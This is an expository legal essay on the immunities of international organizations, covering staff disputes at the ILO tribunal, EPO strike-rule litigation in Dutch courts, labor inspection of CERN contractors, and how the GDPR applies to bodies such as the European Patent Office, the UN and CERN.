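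A single troubled employer can take up much of the ILO Administrative Tribunal's time. In the session that ended in July 2021, 25 of the 43 judgments concerned the European Patent Office, according to a notice from the office's staff union, SUEPO's *Delivery of court decisions of the 132nd session* (2021). A Wikipedia article, *Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization*, puts CERN's total over the tribunal's whole history at 126. By 2018, the ILO had spent several years trying to reduce the backlog with the patent office, and its governing body was also discussing why some organizations had left the tribunal.

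### When immunity is compatible with the right to a court

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to a court hearing about their civil rights, and immunity from jurisdiction restricts that right. The leading judgment on this conflict is *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (European Court of Human Rights, 1999).

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were British programmers who worked from 1977 at the European Space Agency's operations center in Darmstadt, Germany. The agency never hired them directly. A British firm supplied them at first, then a Dublin firm, and by the end they worked through their own company in Jersey. In October 1990, the Dublin firm told them their contracts would end that December.

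The two men sued the agency in the Darmstadt labor court. They argued that they had become its employees under a German statute on temporary labor, which can make workers employees of the business that uses them if the firm that hires them out has no permit. The agency pleaded immunity, and its Council refused to waive it. The German labor courts dismissed the case at all three levels.

The human rights court asked whether the restriction had a legitimate aim, was proportionate to that aim, and left the essence of the right intact. It accepted that immunity protects organizations from interference by individual governments. In assessing proportionality, it considered whether the men had "reasonable alternative means to protect effectively their rights" to be a "material factor". It found that they could have asked the agency's independent Appeals Board for staff disputes to decide whether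 they were really staff, and that they could have claimed damages from the firms that hired them out. The court unanimously found no violation.

The judgment was generous to the agency. It was unclear whether the Appeals Board would have heard claims from two men whom the agency had never employed, and suing the Dublin firm for damages would not have got them jobs in Darmstadt. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had also found no violation, but only by 17 votes to 15.

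Staff should have some alternative to national courts, but it doesn't have to match a national labor court. The judges said that the proportionality test could not be used to force an organization into national litigation over employment conditions under national labor law. An organization can withdraw from the ILO tribunal if it gives its reasons and names a replacement system. If it left its staff with no tribunal, it would put its immunity at risk in European courts.

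### The patent office unions in the Dutch courts

Unions at the European Patent Office tested whether a remedy for individuals is enough when the right belongs to a group. VEOB, a union under Dutch law for staff at Rijswijk, is a branch of SUEPO, which covers staff at all the office's sites. Its members went on strike four times between March and July 2013, and new strike rules took effect on July 1 that year.

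The rules recognized a right to strike for the first time. But they defined a strike as a work stoppage of limited duration over conditions of employment, and they required a vote and advance notice of how long the strike would last. They also let the President set a maximum strike length and the voting procedure, which the President did in Circular 347. Staff lost a twentieth of a month's pay for each day on strike.

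VEOB and SUEPO asked a court in The Hague to suspend the rules and order the organization to bargain with them. In January 2014 the court held that it could hear the case despite the organization's immunity, but rejected the unions' claims.

The appeal court went much further on February 17, 2015. It ordered the organization to give the unions free use of its email system, admit them to collective bargaining, and stop applying the definition of a strike and the President's power to add conditions. It reasoned that the rights at stake were collective and that the ILO tribunal was closed to unions. A single employee could challenge a penalty for striking at the tribunal, but the judges couldn't see how she could bring a dispute over collective bargaining there.

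The appeal court accepted that the lack of an alternative remedy doesn't by itself defeat immunity. It also relied on the importance of union rights in a democracy and on the unions' account of systematic, far-reaching violations, which it found plausible at first sight.

The Dutch government then joined the case on the organization's side. It gave its reasons to members of the lower house in October 2015 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Van Nispen en Ulenbelt*, 2015). The Netherlands would be liable under international law if its courts ignored a treaty immunity, and the appeal ruling covered the whole organization, including its branches in other countries. In the Eerste Kamer, the upper house, the government argued that respecting immunity was fundamental to the country's prestige as a host and its ability to attract international organizations.

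The Netherlands had also voted for the strike rules, which the organization's governing body, the Administrative Council, adopted unanimously in June 2013. The government argued in its defense that staff had been striking on a large scale without any formal rules, which threatened the office's normal operation.

On January 20, 2017, the Supreme Court reversed both lower courts on immunity. Union members could challenge measures taken against them, first internally and then at the ILO tribunal, and contest the underlying rules in the same case. Elected staff representatives could complain to the tribunal about general rules that affect everyone. The Supreme Court admitted that these options were "inferior to those under national law" but found them sufficient. It also rejected the argument that a remedy is ineffective because it comes only after the breach.

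On collective bargaining, the judges relied on the role of the Staff Committee, which must represent all staff under the office's regulations. The unions had not shown that the committee lacked an adequate way to defend bargaining rights at the tribunal.

In its *Statement by the European Patent Office on today's ruling* (2017), the EPO welcomed the Dutch Supreme Court's decision and called immunity essential to the independence of any international organization. The staff union SUEPO replied that the appeal court's findings on fundamental rights still fully stood. Those findings no longer had legal force, because the Supreme Court had set the appeal judgment aside. But the Supreme Court had decided only that Dutch courts lacked jurisdiction, and did not decide whether the strike rules were lawful.

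### What the ILO tribunal decided later

In *Judgment No. 4430* (2021), the ILO Administrative Tribunal ruled on the strike rules in July 2021, eight years after they took effect. The staff who brought the case had first appealed internally, and the office gave its final answer only in September 2019. It rejected their appeals because they hadn't joined the strike on July 2, 2013, and so the rules had not directly affected them. It offered them €450 each for the delay.

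The tribunal set aside all of Circular 347. It held that employees should be able to organize their own strike votes and decide how long to strike, as Kluwer Patent Blog (2021) reported. The complainants received €2,000 in damages and €800 in costs. In a related case, the office had treated a lawful strike as unauthorized absence and deducted a twentieth of a month's pay per day instead of a thirtieth, so someone earning €6,000 a month lost €300 a day instead of €200. The office later repaid the excess, according to a second post on Kluwer Patent Blog (2021).

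This supports the Supreme Court's view that staff could challenge the rules at the tribunal, but that route was slow. The appeal court in The Hague had objected to the limits on strike length in 2015, and staff worked under them for another six years.

The tribunal's next ruling posed a bigger problem for the Supreme Court's reasoning. In early 2022, the tribunal found that the office's 2014 rules for Staff Committee elections violated the staff's freedom of association. It ordered a return to the earlier election rule, according to a union summary published by Techrights (2022), a website critical of the office. The unlawful rules were therefore in force in 2017, when the Supreme Court pointed to the Staff Committee as the channel for defending bargaining rights.

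Neither ruling gave the unions the role in collective bargaining that the appeal court had ordered. A 2017 report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which drafted the European Convention on Human Rights, recommended that international organizations open their remedies to unions and allow appeals against their internal tribunals' decisions.

### Whether Dutch labor inspectors could act

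Dutch labor inspectors could not inspect the Rijswijk office without the President's consent. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister of social affairs, told parliament that the inspectorate had received a report about working conditions there but could not investigate it (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Kerstens en Maij*, 2014). The inspectors discussed the report with the office's management and informed management and the works council of the result, but had no power to do more.

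The organization's Protocol on Privileges and Immunities makes its buildings inviolable, but Article 20 requires the organization to cooperate with national authorities on the observance of laws on public health, labor inspection and similar matters. When members of parliament asked whether the office had to follow Dutch rules on working conditions, Asscher cited this duty but did not say plainly whether Dutch law applied. He added that the office had its own staff rules and was responsible for its own personnel policy.

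The unions asked for an inspection anyway. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kerstens en Tanamal* (2015), the government answered that inspectors would go if management requested a visit and committed to it. Members of parliament thought such a request unlikely, since the complaints were partly about the President. The government thought the Administrative Council had no power of its own to order an investigation. It preferred a voluntary, independent study of all the office's sites, using more than Dutch standards.

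SUEPO later said that five employees had died by suicide within four years and that the office had used its immunity to refuse every independent investigation by local authorities.

Inviolability also affected contractors' staff. Members of parliament asked whether inspectors could at least check on the Dutch employees of a Dutch cleaning firm in the building. The government again answered that inspectors couldn't enter without consent. The cleaning firm had no immunity, and Dutch labor law applied to it as an employer. An inspector could presumably examine its payroll at the firm's own premises, but couldn't enter the building without consent to check whether the cleaners were working safely.

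### One labor law for each contract at CERN

CERN had a different problem with its contractors, because two countries' laws applied to them. Under a 1965 convention between France and Switzerland, French law governs the French part of the site and Swiss law the Swiss part. CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors’ personnel* (2010) gives the example of a painter whose working hours, leave and public holidays change when he finishes a wall in a restaurant and crosses the road to paint a door at the computer center.

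About 100 firms with around 1,000 employees were working permanently on the site, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation du protocole d’amendement de la convention* (2012), the French bill to approve a solution. France and Switzerland amended their convention, and both signed a separate agreement with CERN. For each service contract that covers both sides of the border, the labor law of one country now applies. It is the law of the country where CERN expects the larger share of the work to take place. If that is 60 percent in Switzerland and 40 percent in France, Swiss law applies to the whole contract on these subjects:

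- working hours and rest
- paid leave and public holidays
- minimum pay, including overtime
- the supply of temporary workers
- health and safety at work
- protection of pregnant women, new mothers and young people
- equal treatment and non-discrimination.

CERN decides which side of the border has the larger share of the work before it invites bids. It can count workstations, visits, installations or floor space, as long as the measure is objective. CERN's decision can affect bid prices because minimum pay depends on it. Firms know the decision before they bid, and it stays the same until the contract ends. According to CERN's *Frequently Asked Questions*, if the work shifted across the border for the long term, CERN would put the contract out to tender again.

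Subcontractors follow the main contract if they work in both countries. If they work on only one side, they follow that country's law.

The new rule does not cover hiring, dismissal or staff representation. CERN's *Law Applicable to Contractors' Personnel* says that the law of the contractor's country of origin governs these matters. The treaty instead leaves them to the usual rules for choosing between national laws, in line with the 1965 principle that the law follows the territory. A firm from a third country should rely on the treaty.

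CERN first raised the problem in June 1994, and the solution took effect on January 18, 2014. Some of the delay came from EU law. The negotiators had agreed on both texts by the end of 2006, but in November 2008 the European Commission asked France not to conclude them. A new EU regulation then created a procedure for such agreements, and the Commission gave its permission in March 2010. An EU member state that hosts an international organization may therefore need the Commission's approval before it agrees to a special rule on which law applies.

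### Inspection and accident prevention

National inspectors enter CERN to check on contractors. A memorandum by CERN (1999) sets out how they do this. The labor inspectorates of Geneva and the neighboring French département of Ain approved it by exchange of letters, and CERN still includes it in its list of documents for firms, the *Statement relating to conditions governing the provision of services in France*.

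Contractors at CERN must follow both the host state's safety rules and CERN's own. If French law required a drip tray under solvent drums and CERN's rules didn't, a contractor under French law would still have to use one.

French and Swiss inspectors check compliance with national rules, and CERN's safety staff do the same for CERN's rules. The inspectors normally visit on their own initiative, usually in coordination with CERN, whose representatives may go with them. When necessary, the inspectors send CERN their observations and any decisions about a contractor. CERN also involves them when it examines plans for new buildings and installations, so they can object to a dangerous design before anyone works there.

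A joint committee of CERN and the national bodies coordinates accident prevention, and contractors can attend when a problem concerns them. On sites where several contractors together put in more than 10,000 working days (roughly 45 people working for a year), it must set up a separate health and safety committee for the firms involved.

Contractors remain liable for their own failures, no matter who has inspected their work. CERN does not become liable for a contractor's accident just because CERN's safety staff checked the site.

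The 2010 amendment strengthened these arrangements by letting each country's inspectors visit the whole site, on both sides of the border, to check that firms are following that country's law. It also preserves CERN's authority over its site, so some inviolability remains. In practice, though, CERN has accepted the kind of inspection that the patent office refused, while keeping its own staff outside the arrangement.

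### An electrician injured on the French side

Suppose an electrician gets a severe shock in a substation on the French part of CERN's site. She works for a firm whose contract covers both sides of the border, with 60 percent of the work in Switzerland.

1. **Rescue.** CERN's fire and rescue service responds under the 2016 emergency treaty.
2. **Safety law.** Swiss law on health and safety at work applies, although the accident happened in France. CERN's electrical safety rules apply as well.
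3. **Investigation.** Geneva's labor inspectors can cross to the French side and investigate under their own procedures. French inspectors join them if French law requires a joint visit. CERN's safety staff look into any breach of CERN's rules.
4. **Prosecution.** If the firm broke Swiss safety law, the Swiss authorities prosecute it.
5. **Compensation.** Accident insurance isn't on the list of subjects under the single law, so the usual rules decide which country's scheme pays. The firm has no immunity, so any claim she has against it can go to an ordinary court.

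The electrician's position is weaker if CERN caused the accident, for example by telling her that a cable was dead when it was live. CERN's immunity would block her claim in court, and she can't use the ILO tribunal either, because she isn't on CERN's staff.

If the firm worked only on the French side, French safety law would apply and French inspectors would investigate. If a temporary agency had supplied her directly to CERN, then under the memorandum she would be treated like CERN's own personnel for the safety duties that fall on whoever uses her labor.

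If she were on CERN's staff, CERN's safety rules would apply, and a dispute over her treatment would go through CERN's internal procedures and then to the ILO tribunal. The memorandum gives national inspectors no role in her case. At ITER, French labor inspectors could question her regardless of who employed her.

### Staff under German labor law

An organization can also put some of its own staff under local labor law. The European Space Research Organisation, a predecessor of the European Space Agency, did this in its 1967 agreement with Germany on the Darmstadt center. German law governed a staff member's terms of employment where the organization's staff regulations did not. Disputes with staff in Germany went to the German courts if they were outside the jurisdiction of the organization's Appeals Board.

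This arrangement would suit locally hired cleaners, guards or technicians whom an organization doesn't want to include in its international pay and pension system. It also lets everyone the organization employs take a dispute to either the Appeals Board or a German court, so nobody is left without a forum as the two programmers were.

Waite and Kennedy tried to rely on this clause, but by then the space agency had replaced the research organization. The agency's founding convention transferred its predecessor's rights and obligations to it, but the first two German courts held that the agency was a new organization with its own immunity and that the old clause did not bind it. The Federal Labour Court did not decide that question, because the agency had never employed the two men and so the clause did not cover them. An organization that accepts local labor law for some staff should therefore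 state that the commitment also binds any successor.

An organization can accept local law for some staff and still keep access to the ILO tribunal for the others. The tribunal's statute excludes bodies that must apply national law to their officials, but only if they are not intergovernmental.

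## Personal data and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation

International organizations keep salary and medical records on their staff, and many also hold data on outsiders, such as inventors who apply for patents or refugees who register for food aid. In the EU, the main law on such data is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018. It covers almost any use of information about an identifiable person. People can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected, and national data protection authorities can investigate and fine those who break the rules.

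The GDPR mentions international organizations repeatedly but never states whether they have to comply with it. It does restrict who can send them personal data. A university or a software company may therefore refuse to give an organization data until it accepts European standards, even if no regulator can fine it.

### What the regulation covers and leaves out

Article 4(26) defines an international organization as a body governed by public international law, or one based on an agreement between two or more countries. A developer created by treaty would fit this definition. The definition matters mainly for Chapter V (Articles 44 to 50), which sets conditions for sending personal data to foreign countries and to international organizations. These conditions apply wherever the organization is located, so a university in Munich that sends a list of inventors to the European Patent Office across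 town is making an international transfer.

Article 3, on territorial scope, applies the GDPR to any controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) or processor (whoever handles data on a controller's behalf) with an establishment in the EU. It also covers some bodies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in it or monitor their behavior. Read literally, the article covers the patent office in Munich. Article 2 lists exceptions, such as purely personal use at home, but doesn't include international organizations among them.

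*The GDPR and International Organizations* (Kuner, 2020) gives arguments for and against exempting international organizations from the regulation. The drafters grouped organizations with foreign countries, which suggests that they saw organizations as having their own law, and the EU has to respect international law. But the drafters did not include organizations in the list of exceptions, and Article 44 extends the transfer conditions to data that one organization passes on to another. Kuner, a law professor in Brussels, adds that some bodies that call themselves international organizations are little more than frameworks for occasional diplomacy, which makes a blanket exemption harder to justify.

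### Whether immunity makes the GDPR inapplicable

The European Commission said in February 2019 that the GDPR does not apply to international organizations, "even when located in the EU", because of their privileges and immunities. It took this position at a meeting of a committee on EU migration and security funds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) quoted the meeting's record in comments to the European Data Protection Board, the body in which national data protection authorities agree on guidance.

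The board has been more careful, stating in its guidelines on Article 3 only that the GDPR applies "without prejudice to" international law on the immunities of organizations. Kuner called this little more than a statement of the obvious, because nobody disputes that a regulator can't enforce the GDPR against an immune body. He found the Commission's position unconvincing without further explanation, since diplomatic law has long held that immunity prevents enforcement but doesn't remove legal liability.

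The ICRC's data protection office, which Massimo Marelli headed at the time, took the opposite view, arguing that once data reach an organization, immunity is a procedural barrier to enforcing the GDPR. The organization in effect becomes its own jurisdiction, where only its own rules apply. On this view, Chapter V exists because the GDPR stops applying at that point, so the sender has to secure protection before the transfer.

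The ICRC's account explains well why the GDPR's transfer rules exist, but a barrier to enforcing a law doesn't by itself show that the law doesn't apply. Lawyers disagree about fire codes and staff rules because of the same uncertainty over whether a law that can't be enforced still applies.

The EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) gives Kuner some support. It distinguishes privileges, which generally exempt an organization from the substance of a law (such as a tax law), from immunities, which exempt it from legal process and enforcement. If that distinction is right, immunity alone can't make the GDPR inapplicable, and the Commission would need to point to a privilege.

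The board's 2021 draft guidelines on transfers described the recipient as either located in a foreign country or an international organization, "irrespective of whether or not this importer is subject to the GDPR". The ICRC objected that this wording implied an international organization might be subject to the GDPR, and proposed applying the phrase only to recipients in foreign countries. The board made that change in its final text of February 2023.

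### How EU courts would treat an organization's treaty

The EU's Court of Justice has not decided whether the GDPR binds international organizations. Kuner hoped that a pending German case would lead the court to assess data protection at Interpol, the international police organization, but the court decided that case in 2021 without doing so. If the question comes up again, two doctrines of EU law will matter.

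The first is a duty to read EU law consistently with international obligations. In *Intertanko* (2008), shipowners challenged an EU directive as conflicting with a treaty on pollution from ships. The EU wasn't a party to the treaty, so the court refused to test the directive against it. But all the member states were parties, and the court held that it had to take the treaty into account when interpreting the directive. Kuner suggests that a similar duty could apply to the immunities that member states have granted to organizations. He also relies on the duty of sincere cooperation, which requires the EU and its members to avoid putting each other in breach of their obligations.

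Suppose Bavaria's data protection authority ordered the European Patent Office to delete a file. All 27 EU states belong to the European Patent Organisation, whose Protocol on Privileges and Immunities protects its archives and shields it from jurisdiction. A court could avoid a conflict with the protocol by reading the GDPR's enforcement powers as not extending to the office, without deciding that the rest of the GDPR is inapplicable there. Consistent interpretation therefore supports the office's immunity from enforcement more clearly than its exemption from the GDPR as a whole.

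The UN has a stronger case, because the General Convention protects its property and assets from interference by "legislative action" as well as by courts and officials. The UN counts its data as property and assets.

The second doctrine comes from Article 351 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. It preserves the rights and obligations under treaties that a member state made with non-EU countries before 1958, or before it joined the EU if that was later. The member state must take steps to remove any conflict with EU law, but in the meantime it can honor the older treaty.

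Article 351's cut-off dates exclude many organizations. France granted CERN its status in 1965, seven years too late. Germany and the Netherlands, where most of the European Patent Office's staff work, were founding members of the EU's predecessor, so the 1973 European Patent Convention also came too late for them. Austria could rely on Article 351 because it joined the convention in 1979 and the EU only in 1995. The article would not protect a treaty signed today by any current member state.

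The UN Charter of 1945 is old enough for Article 351 to cover it, and its Article 103 gives it priority over other treaties. *Is the EU Engaging in Impermissible Indirect Regulation of UN Action?*, on EJIL: Talk!, explains why the UN is still in an awkward position. The EU never signed the Charter or the General Convention, so the UN has to invoke the obligations of individual member states, or rules of EU law that it has no standing to enforce. In *Kadi* (2008), a case about UN sanctions, the Court of Justice also held that Article 351 can't override fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection.

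### A university that wants to send data to an organization

The GDPR binds senders in the EU, whether or not it applies directly to international organizations. For example, it would bind a public university in Belgium that had interviewed 2,000 patients about a new disease and wanted to send the records to the World Health Organization (WHO) in Geneva.

1. **A lawful basis.** The university first needs a legal ground for using the data this way at all, such as the patients' consent or a public task. Health data need an additional justification.
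2. **Adequacy.** If the Commission has adopted an adequacy decision for the recipient, the university can send the data without further permission. An adequacy decision finds that a country or organization protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's. Switzerland has one, but this presumably doesn't help, because Swiss data protection law doesn't cover the WHO. Only one organization has a decision of its own, and it isn't the WHO.
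3. **Safeguards.** The university can agree on protections with the WHO. If both sign a legally binding and enforceable instrument, no regulator has to approve it. A non-binding administrative arrangement needs the approval of the Belgian data protection authority. Either way, the patients must have enforceable rights and effective remedies.
4. **Exceptions.** Article 49 allows some transfers without safeguards, for instance with the patient's explicit consent after a warning about the risks, for important reasons of public interest, or to protect someone's life. These exceptions suit an urgent outbreak report better than monthly deliveries for years.
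5. **No transfer.** If none of this works, the university can send anonymous statistics, which the GDPR doesn't cover.

Most exporters of personal data to foreign companies use the European Commission's standard contractual clauses, a ready-made contract. The Commission's *New standard contractual clauses* promotes them as needing no prior approval. But the Commission's answers to common questions exclude international organizations from these clauses. *GDPR questions and answers*, by the Polish data protection firm ODO 24, passes on the Commission's advice to use tailored agreements or approved arrangements instead. These take more negotiation, and a small university may not have a lawyer who knows the law of international organizations.

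The European Data Protection Supervisor has published a model of such an arrangement for the EU's own institutions. The criteria are the same as under the GDPR, according to EDPS (2024). The two sides must list specific purposes, and a general reference to the organization's mandate isn't enough. The organization must report data breaches without delay and answer people's requests within a month. The sender must also assess the laws of any country where the organization will process the data, in case that country's authorities demand it.

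A non-binding arrangement can't create rights for patients, so it has to rely on rights that the organization's internal rules already provide. If the WHO's rules didn't let outsiders see their data or obtain redress, the university should seek a binding agreement instead. Organizations have a practical reason to write good internal rules, because such rules let them use the simpler, non-binding arrangement.

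Chapter V of the GDPR covers only data that a controller or processor passes on, so it does not apply when people send their own data. An inventor who types her address into the patent office's website makes no transfer in the legal sense, but her employer's lawyers do if they file the application.

### The UN's objections

The transfer rules bind the Belgian university, but much of the burden falls on the organization, which has to accept terms it would never accept from a regulator. Kuner calls this "soft enforcement". An EU agency may make GDPR compliance a condition of funding, or a supplier may insist on a clause in its contract. Organizations find such terms harder to resist than a court order, because the only way to avoid them may be to refuse the deal.

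The UN told the board in May 2020 that the rules made its suppliers and aid partners reluctant to share data and complicated EU funding for its programs. The reluctance is understandable, because a company that breaks the transfer rules risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. United Nations (2022) restated the 2020 comments in full because nobody had resolved the problem.

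United Nations' *Impact of European Union Data Protection Law* (2024), a letter from the UN's legal counsel, Miguel de Serpa Soares, went further. He argued that the EU may not regulate the UN "directly or indirectly", and that UN data are inviolable wherever they are and whoever holds them. He had two specific complaints:

- The model arrangement for EU institutions restricted how the UN could pass data on, and set up oversight and redress that conflicted with the UN's own legal framework and its rules on auditing.
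- The Commission had drafted standard clauses for organizations that put the contract under the GDPR and a national law, and let individuals enforce their rights against the UN.

He asked the board for guidelines assuring senders that they could lawfully transfer data to the UN. The board's chair, Anu Talus, declined to promise any (Talus, 2024). She wrote that bodies under EU law have to follow the transfer rules, and that existing guidance already takes account of immunities, for example by letting organizations provide redress through bodies other than national courts. The clauses were only a first working draft. The Commission had begun drafting them at the request of organizations themselves, to help EU processors send them data, and no organization would have to use the final clauses.

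The UN is right that the clauses clash with its immunity, since it can't both be immune from national courts and promise individuals a claim under national law. Its broader argument, that the exemption should also cover private firms that handle data on its behalf, is weaker because a Belgian university or a French cloud company has no immunity of its own. JD Supra's *How does GDPR apply to the transfer of personal data* quotes a 2020 letter in which the board told the UN that EU firms working for a body outside the GDPR have "specific (and limited) obligations".

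The UN's own privacy rules would also give it trouble getting an adequacy decision, even if it wanted one. CKN's *The Legal Protection of International Organisations' Data* (2023) summarizes a study by Aude Géry and Anne-Thida Norodom of European data that might end up at a UN data center in China. They found that the data was in principle well protected from the Chinese government, because UN data is immune and inviolable wherever it is held. But the UN's privacy principles were broad and flexible, and the UN tended to interpret them in favor of its own needs. They concluded that the protection did not appear equivalent to the EU's.

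### How the European Patent Organisation obtained an adequacy decision

The European Patent Organisation chose to meet the EU's standard through its own rules. It receives almost 200,000 patent applications a year, which contain the names and addresses of inventors and others. Companies, law firms and national patent offices across the EU send it these data, and all of them needed a legal basis for each transfer.

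The European Patent Organisation's Administrative Council adopted new Data Protection Rules for the European Patent Office on June 30, 2021. The rules closely follow the regulation that governs the EU's own institutions, and that regulation mirrors the GDPR. They give people rights that include seeing, correcting and erasing their data, with some limits for patents. For example, the office won't rewrite an old patent document when someone mentioned in it moves.

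Two bodies supervise the rules:

- **The Data Protection Officer** audits departments and investigates problems, with access to all offices and data. The President of the office appoints the officer for three to five years. The officer carried out three audits in 2023 and four in 2024.
- **The Data Protection Board** has three outside experts, whom the President appoints for renewable three-year terms. None may have worked for the office in the previous ten years. (This board is separate from the EU-wide one.)

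Under a July 2024 decision by the President, corrective measures that the officer recommends after an audit or inspection become binding once the office's board validates them. Before that decision, the office could presumably ignore them.

Suppose the office sent an inventor's private phone number to a competitor by mistake:

1. She has three months from learning of it to ask the responsible department for a review. The department must consult the officer and normally answer within a month.
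2. If she is dissatisfied, she has another three months to complain to the office's board, which examines the case and can recommend compensation.
3. The President makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, but has to give written reasons.
4. If the inventor still disagrees, she can ask for arbitration. The head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague appoints an independent arbitrator, whose award is binding. The office pays the arbitrator, though the inventor normally pays her own lawyer.

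A member of staff would go to the ILO Administrative Tribunal at the fourth step.

The main weakness is that the President appoints the officer and the experts, is in charge of the office's use of data, and decides whether to follow the experts' advice on a complaint. Independent arbitration makes up for much of this, since outsiders get a binding ruling from someone the President didn't choose. But the hearings are private, and few people will go through four stages over a minor matter such as a phone number.

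*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/1382* (2025) found these rules adequate on July 15. The European Commission had begun the formal procedure on March 4 and asked the EU-wide board for its opinion the next day. On May 5, the board gave an opinion that was favorable overall but asked for clarification on several points, most of which the Commission addressed in the final text.

| Reservation in the May opinion | Final decision in July |
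|---|---|
| It should be clear who is responsible when department heads decide how to use data | The office remains responsible when it delegates |
| No explicit rule keeps up the level of protection when the office sends data to authorities in its member states | The level of protection must be maintained, according to the officer's guidance |
| The experts' opinions on complaints don't bind the President | Still not binding, but the complainant can cite them on appeal |
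| The duty to cooperate with national authorities might conflict with immunity | The President has discretion and can reject a request |

The second point matters because the organization's 39 member states include non-EU countries such as Türkiye and Serbia. All of them are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights and to a Council of Europe treaty on data protection. The EU-wide board replied that ratification may not be enough, since much depends on how each country carries out the treaties. No police force or intelligence agency had yet asked the office for data, so these rules were untested.

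On the third point, the board had invited the Commission to ensure that the experts' powers over complaints were binding, but they still aren't. The Commission argues that the system as a whole has to provide equivalent protection but need not copy the EU's point by point. The arbitration stage makes this defensible for outsiders. Staff, however, have to go to the ILO tribunal for a binding ruling, and the dispute over strike rules took years there.

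### What the decision changed

This was the first adequacy decision for an international organization. McGrath and Campinos (2025), in *Joint statement by Michael McGrath and António Campinos*, said that companies and public bodies in the EU could now send data to the patent office "freely", without additional safeguards. (McGrath is the EU commissioner responsible and Campinos is the office's President.)

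The Commission's adequacy decision resembles the homologation of CERN's radiation rules, since in both cases the organization writes its own rules and an outside authority judges whether they are good enough. An organization's AI rules could be handled the same way. But homologation is part of a treaty that provides for arbitration, while the Commission adopted its decision alone and can withdraw it.

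That gives the EU leverage even though it has no power to inspect the office. The Commission must review the decision at least every four years, so by July 2029, and will ask the office for full information. If protection weakens, the Commission first asks for corrections by a deadline and can then suspend or repeal the decision. It can do the same if the office won't cooperate with the review. The office would remain immune, but every company that sends it data would have to negotiate safeguards again.

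If someone complains to a national authority that the office's data protection is inadequate, the authority can't block transfers itself, because the Commission's decision binds it. But it can take its doubts to a national court, which can refer them to the Court of Justice. The Court of Justice has struck down two earlier EU decisions on transfers to the United States. Though it has no jurisdiction over the European Patent Organisation, it could examine the organization's data rules in detail when reviewing the Commission's decision.

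The EU-wide board encouraged the Commission to "develop, expand and multiply" such decisions, but so far it hasn't. As of August 2026, the European Commission's web page *Adequacy decisions* listed renewals for the United Kingdom in December 2025 and a new decision for Brazil in January 2026, but none for another international organization. The patent organization attends meetings of holders of adequacy decisions alongside countries such as Japan and Uruguay, according to *Strengthening data protection worldwide*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

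### Recital 6 and the question it leaves open

The adequacy decision leaves open whether the GDPR binds the patent office itself. Recital 6 provides that the decision "should not affect the direct application" of the GDPR to "such entities" if they meet the territorial scope conditions in Article 3.

It isn't clear which entities the Commission meant. The preceding sentence mentions both "controllers and processors in the Union", who send the data, and the European Patent Organisation, which receives it. If the recital refers to the senders, it adds little, because nobody thought that a German company would escape the GDPR by sending data to the patent office. If it refers to the organization, the GDPR could apply directly to most of the patent office's work, contrary to what the Commission said in 2019. The office has its headquarters in Munich and so would seem to meet the conditions in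 Article 3.

The Commission probably adapted the sentence from its adequacy decisions on countries, without meaning to change its position on organizations. A similar sentence makes sense in those decisions because, for example, a South Korean company that sells to customers in Germany may have to follow the GDPR directly, even though South Korea has an adequacy decision. A recital also can't impose obligations by itself, and the operative articles of the decision cover only transfers to the organization.

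The rest of the decision fits the Commission's older view better, since it assesses the office under the office's own rules and treats the office as a recipient outside the EU's system. But this doesn't prove that the GDPR doesn't apply, because a body can be subject to the GDPR and also receive a transfer. The Commission could end the uncertainty by publicly stating its position and its reasons, as Kuner asked it to do in 2020.

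Applying the GDPR directly to the European Patent Office would make little difference to the inventor whose phone number was leaked. The Bavarian authority still couldn't enforce it against the office without a waiver of immunity. Her arbitrator would apply the European Patent Convention, the office's data rules and international law, but not the GDPR. Direct application would matter more if the office waived its immunity, or if it ran a database jointly with a company that has none.

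### The Swiss exclusion and CERN's own rules

Switzerland's revised Federal Act on Data Protection, in force since September 1, 2023, expressly excludes personal data processed by international organizations and similar bodies that enjoy immunity from jurisdiction in Switzerland. This exclusion is listed with the others in Article 2, whereas the GDPR's list of exclusions does not mention international organizations. The previous Swiss act made such an exception only for the ICRC.

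An organization must have immunity to qualify for this exemption from local law. The exemption disadvantages the people whose personal data the organization holds. Even if the organization waived its immunity for one lawsuit, those people would probably have to rely on its own rules instead of the act.

CERN operates in both Switzerland and France. The Swiss act excludes it. In France, EU law applies to everyone else, but whether the GDPR applies to CERN is unsettled. CERN doesn't accept that there is any doubt. Its privacy website states that it is not subject to national or "supranational" data protection laws, including the GDPR, and cites the European Data Protection Board's guidance on immunities. That guidance preserves CERN's immunities but doesn't fully support its claim.

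CERN's internal rules on personal data are in Operational Circular No. 11. They cover everyone whose data CERN processes, including suppliers and members of the public, and anyone who processes data on its behalf. The current version dates from February 1, 2026 (CERN 2026). It replaced rules from 2019 and clarified matters such as consent, the role of outside firms and assessments of risky projects. According to *Operational Circular No. 11 (Rev.1)*, the aim is to reduce "both legal and reputational risks".

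The circular gives people eight rights, which they exercise by writing to the CERN service that controls the data, according to CERN's *Terminology*. A Data Privacy Adviser is the organization's central expert on data privacy. CERN handles disputes under its internal rules or, where necessary, by arbitration.

*Is Zenodo compliant with the EU GDPR and/or the Swiss FADP?*, a help page for the research archive that CERN hosts, describes the circular as comparable to the GDPR and the Swiss act. This is CERN's own assessment, and no outside authority has recognized its privacy rules as equivalent in the way France and Switzerland recognize its radiation rules. The European Patent Organisation made a similar claim about its own rules, but the Commission and the EU-wide board then examined those rules and questioned some points.

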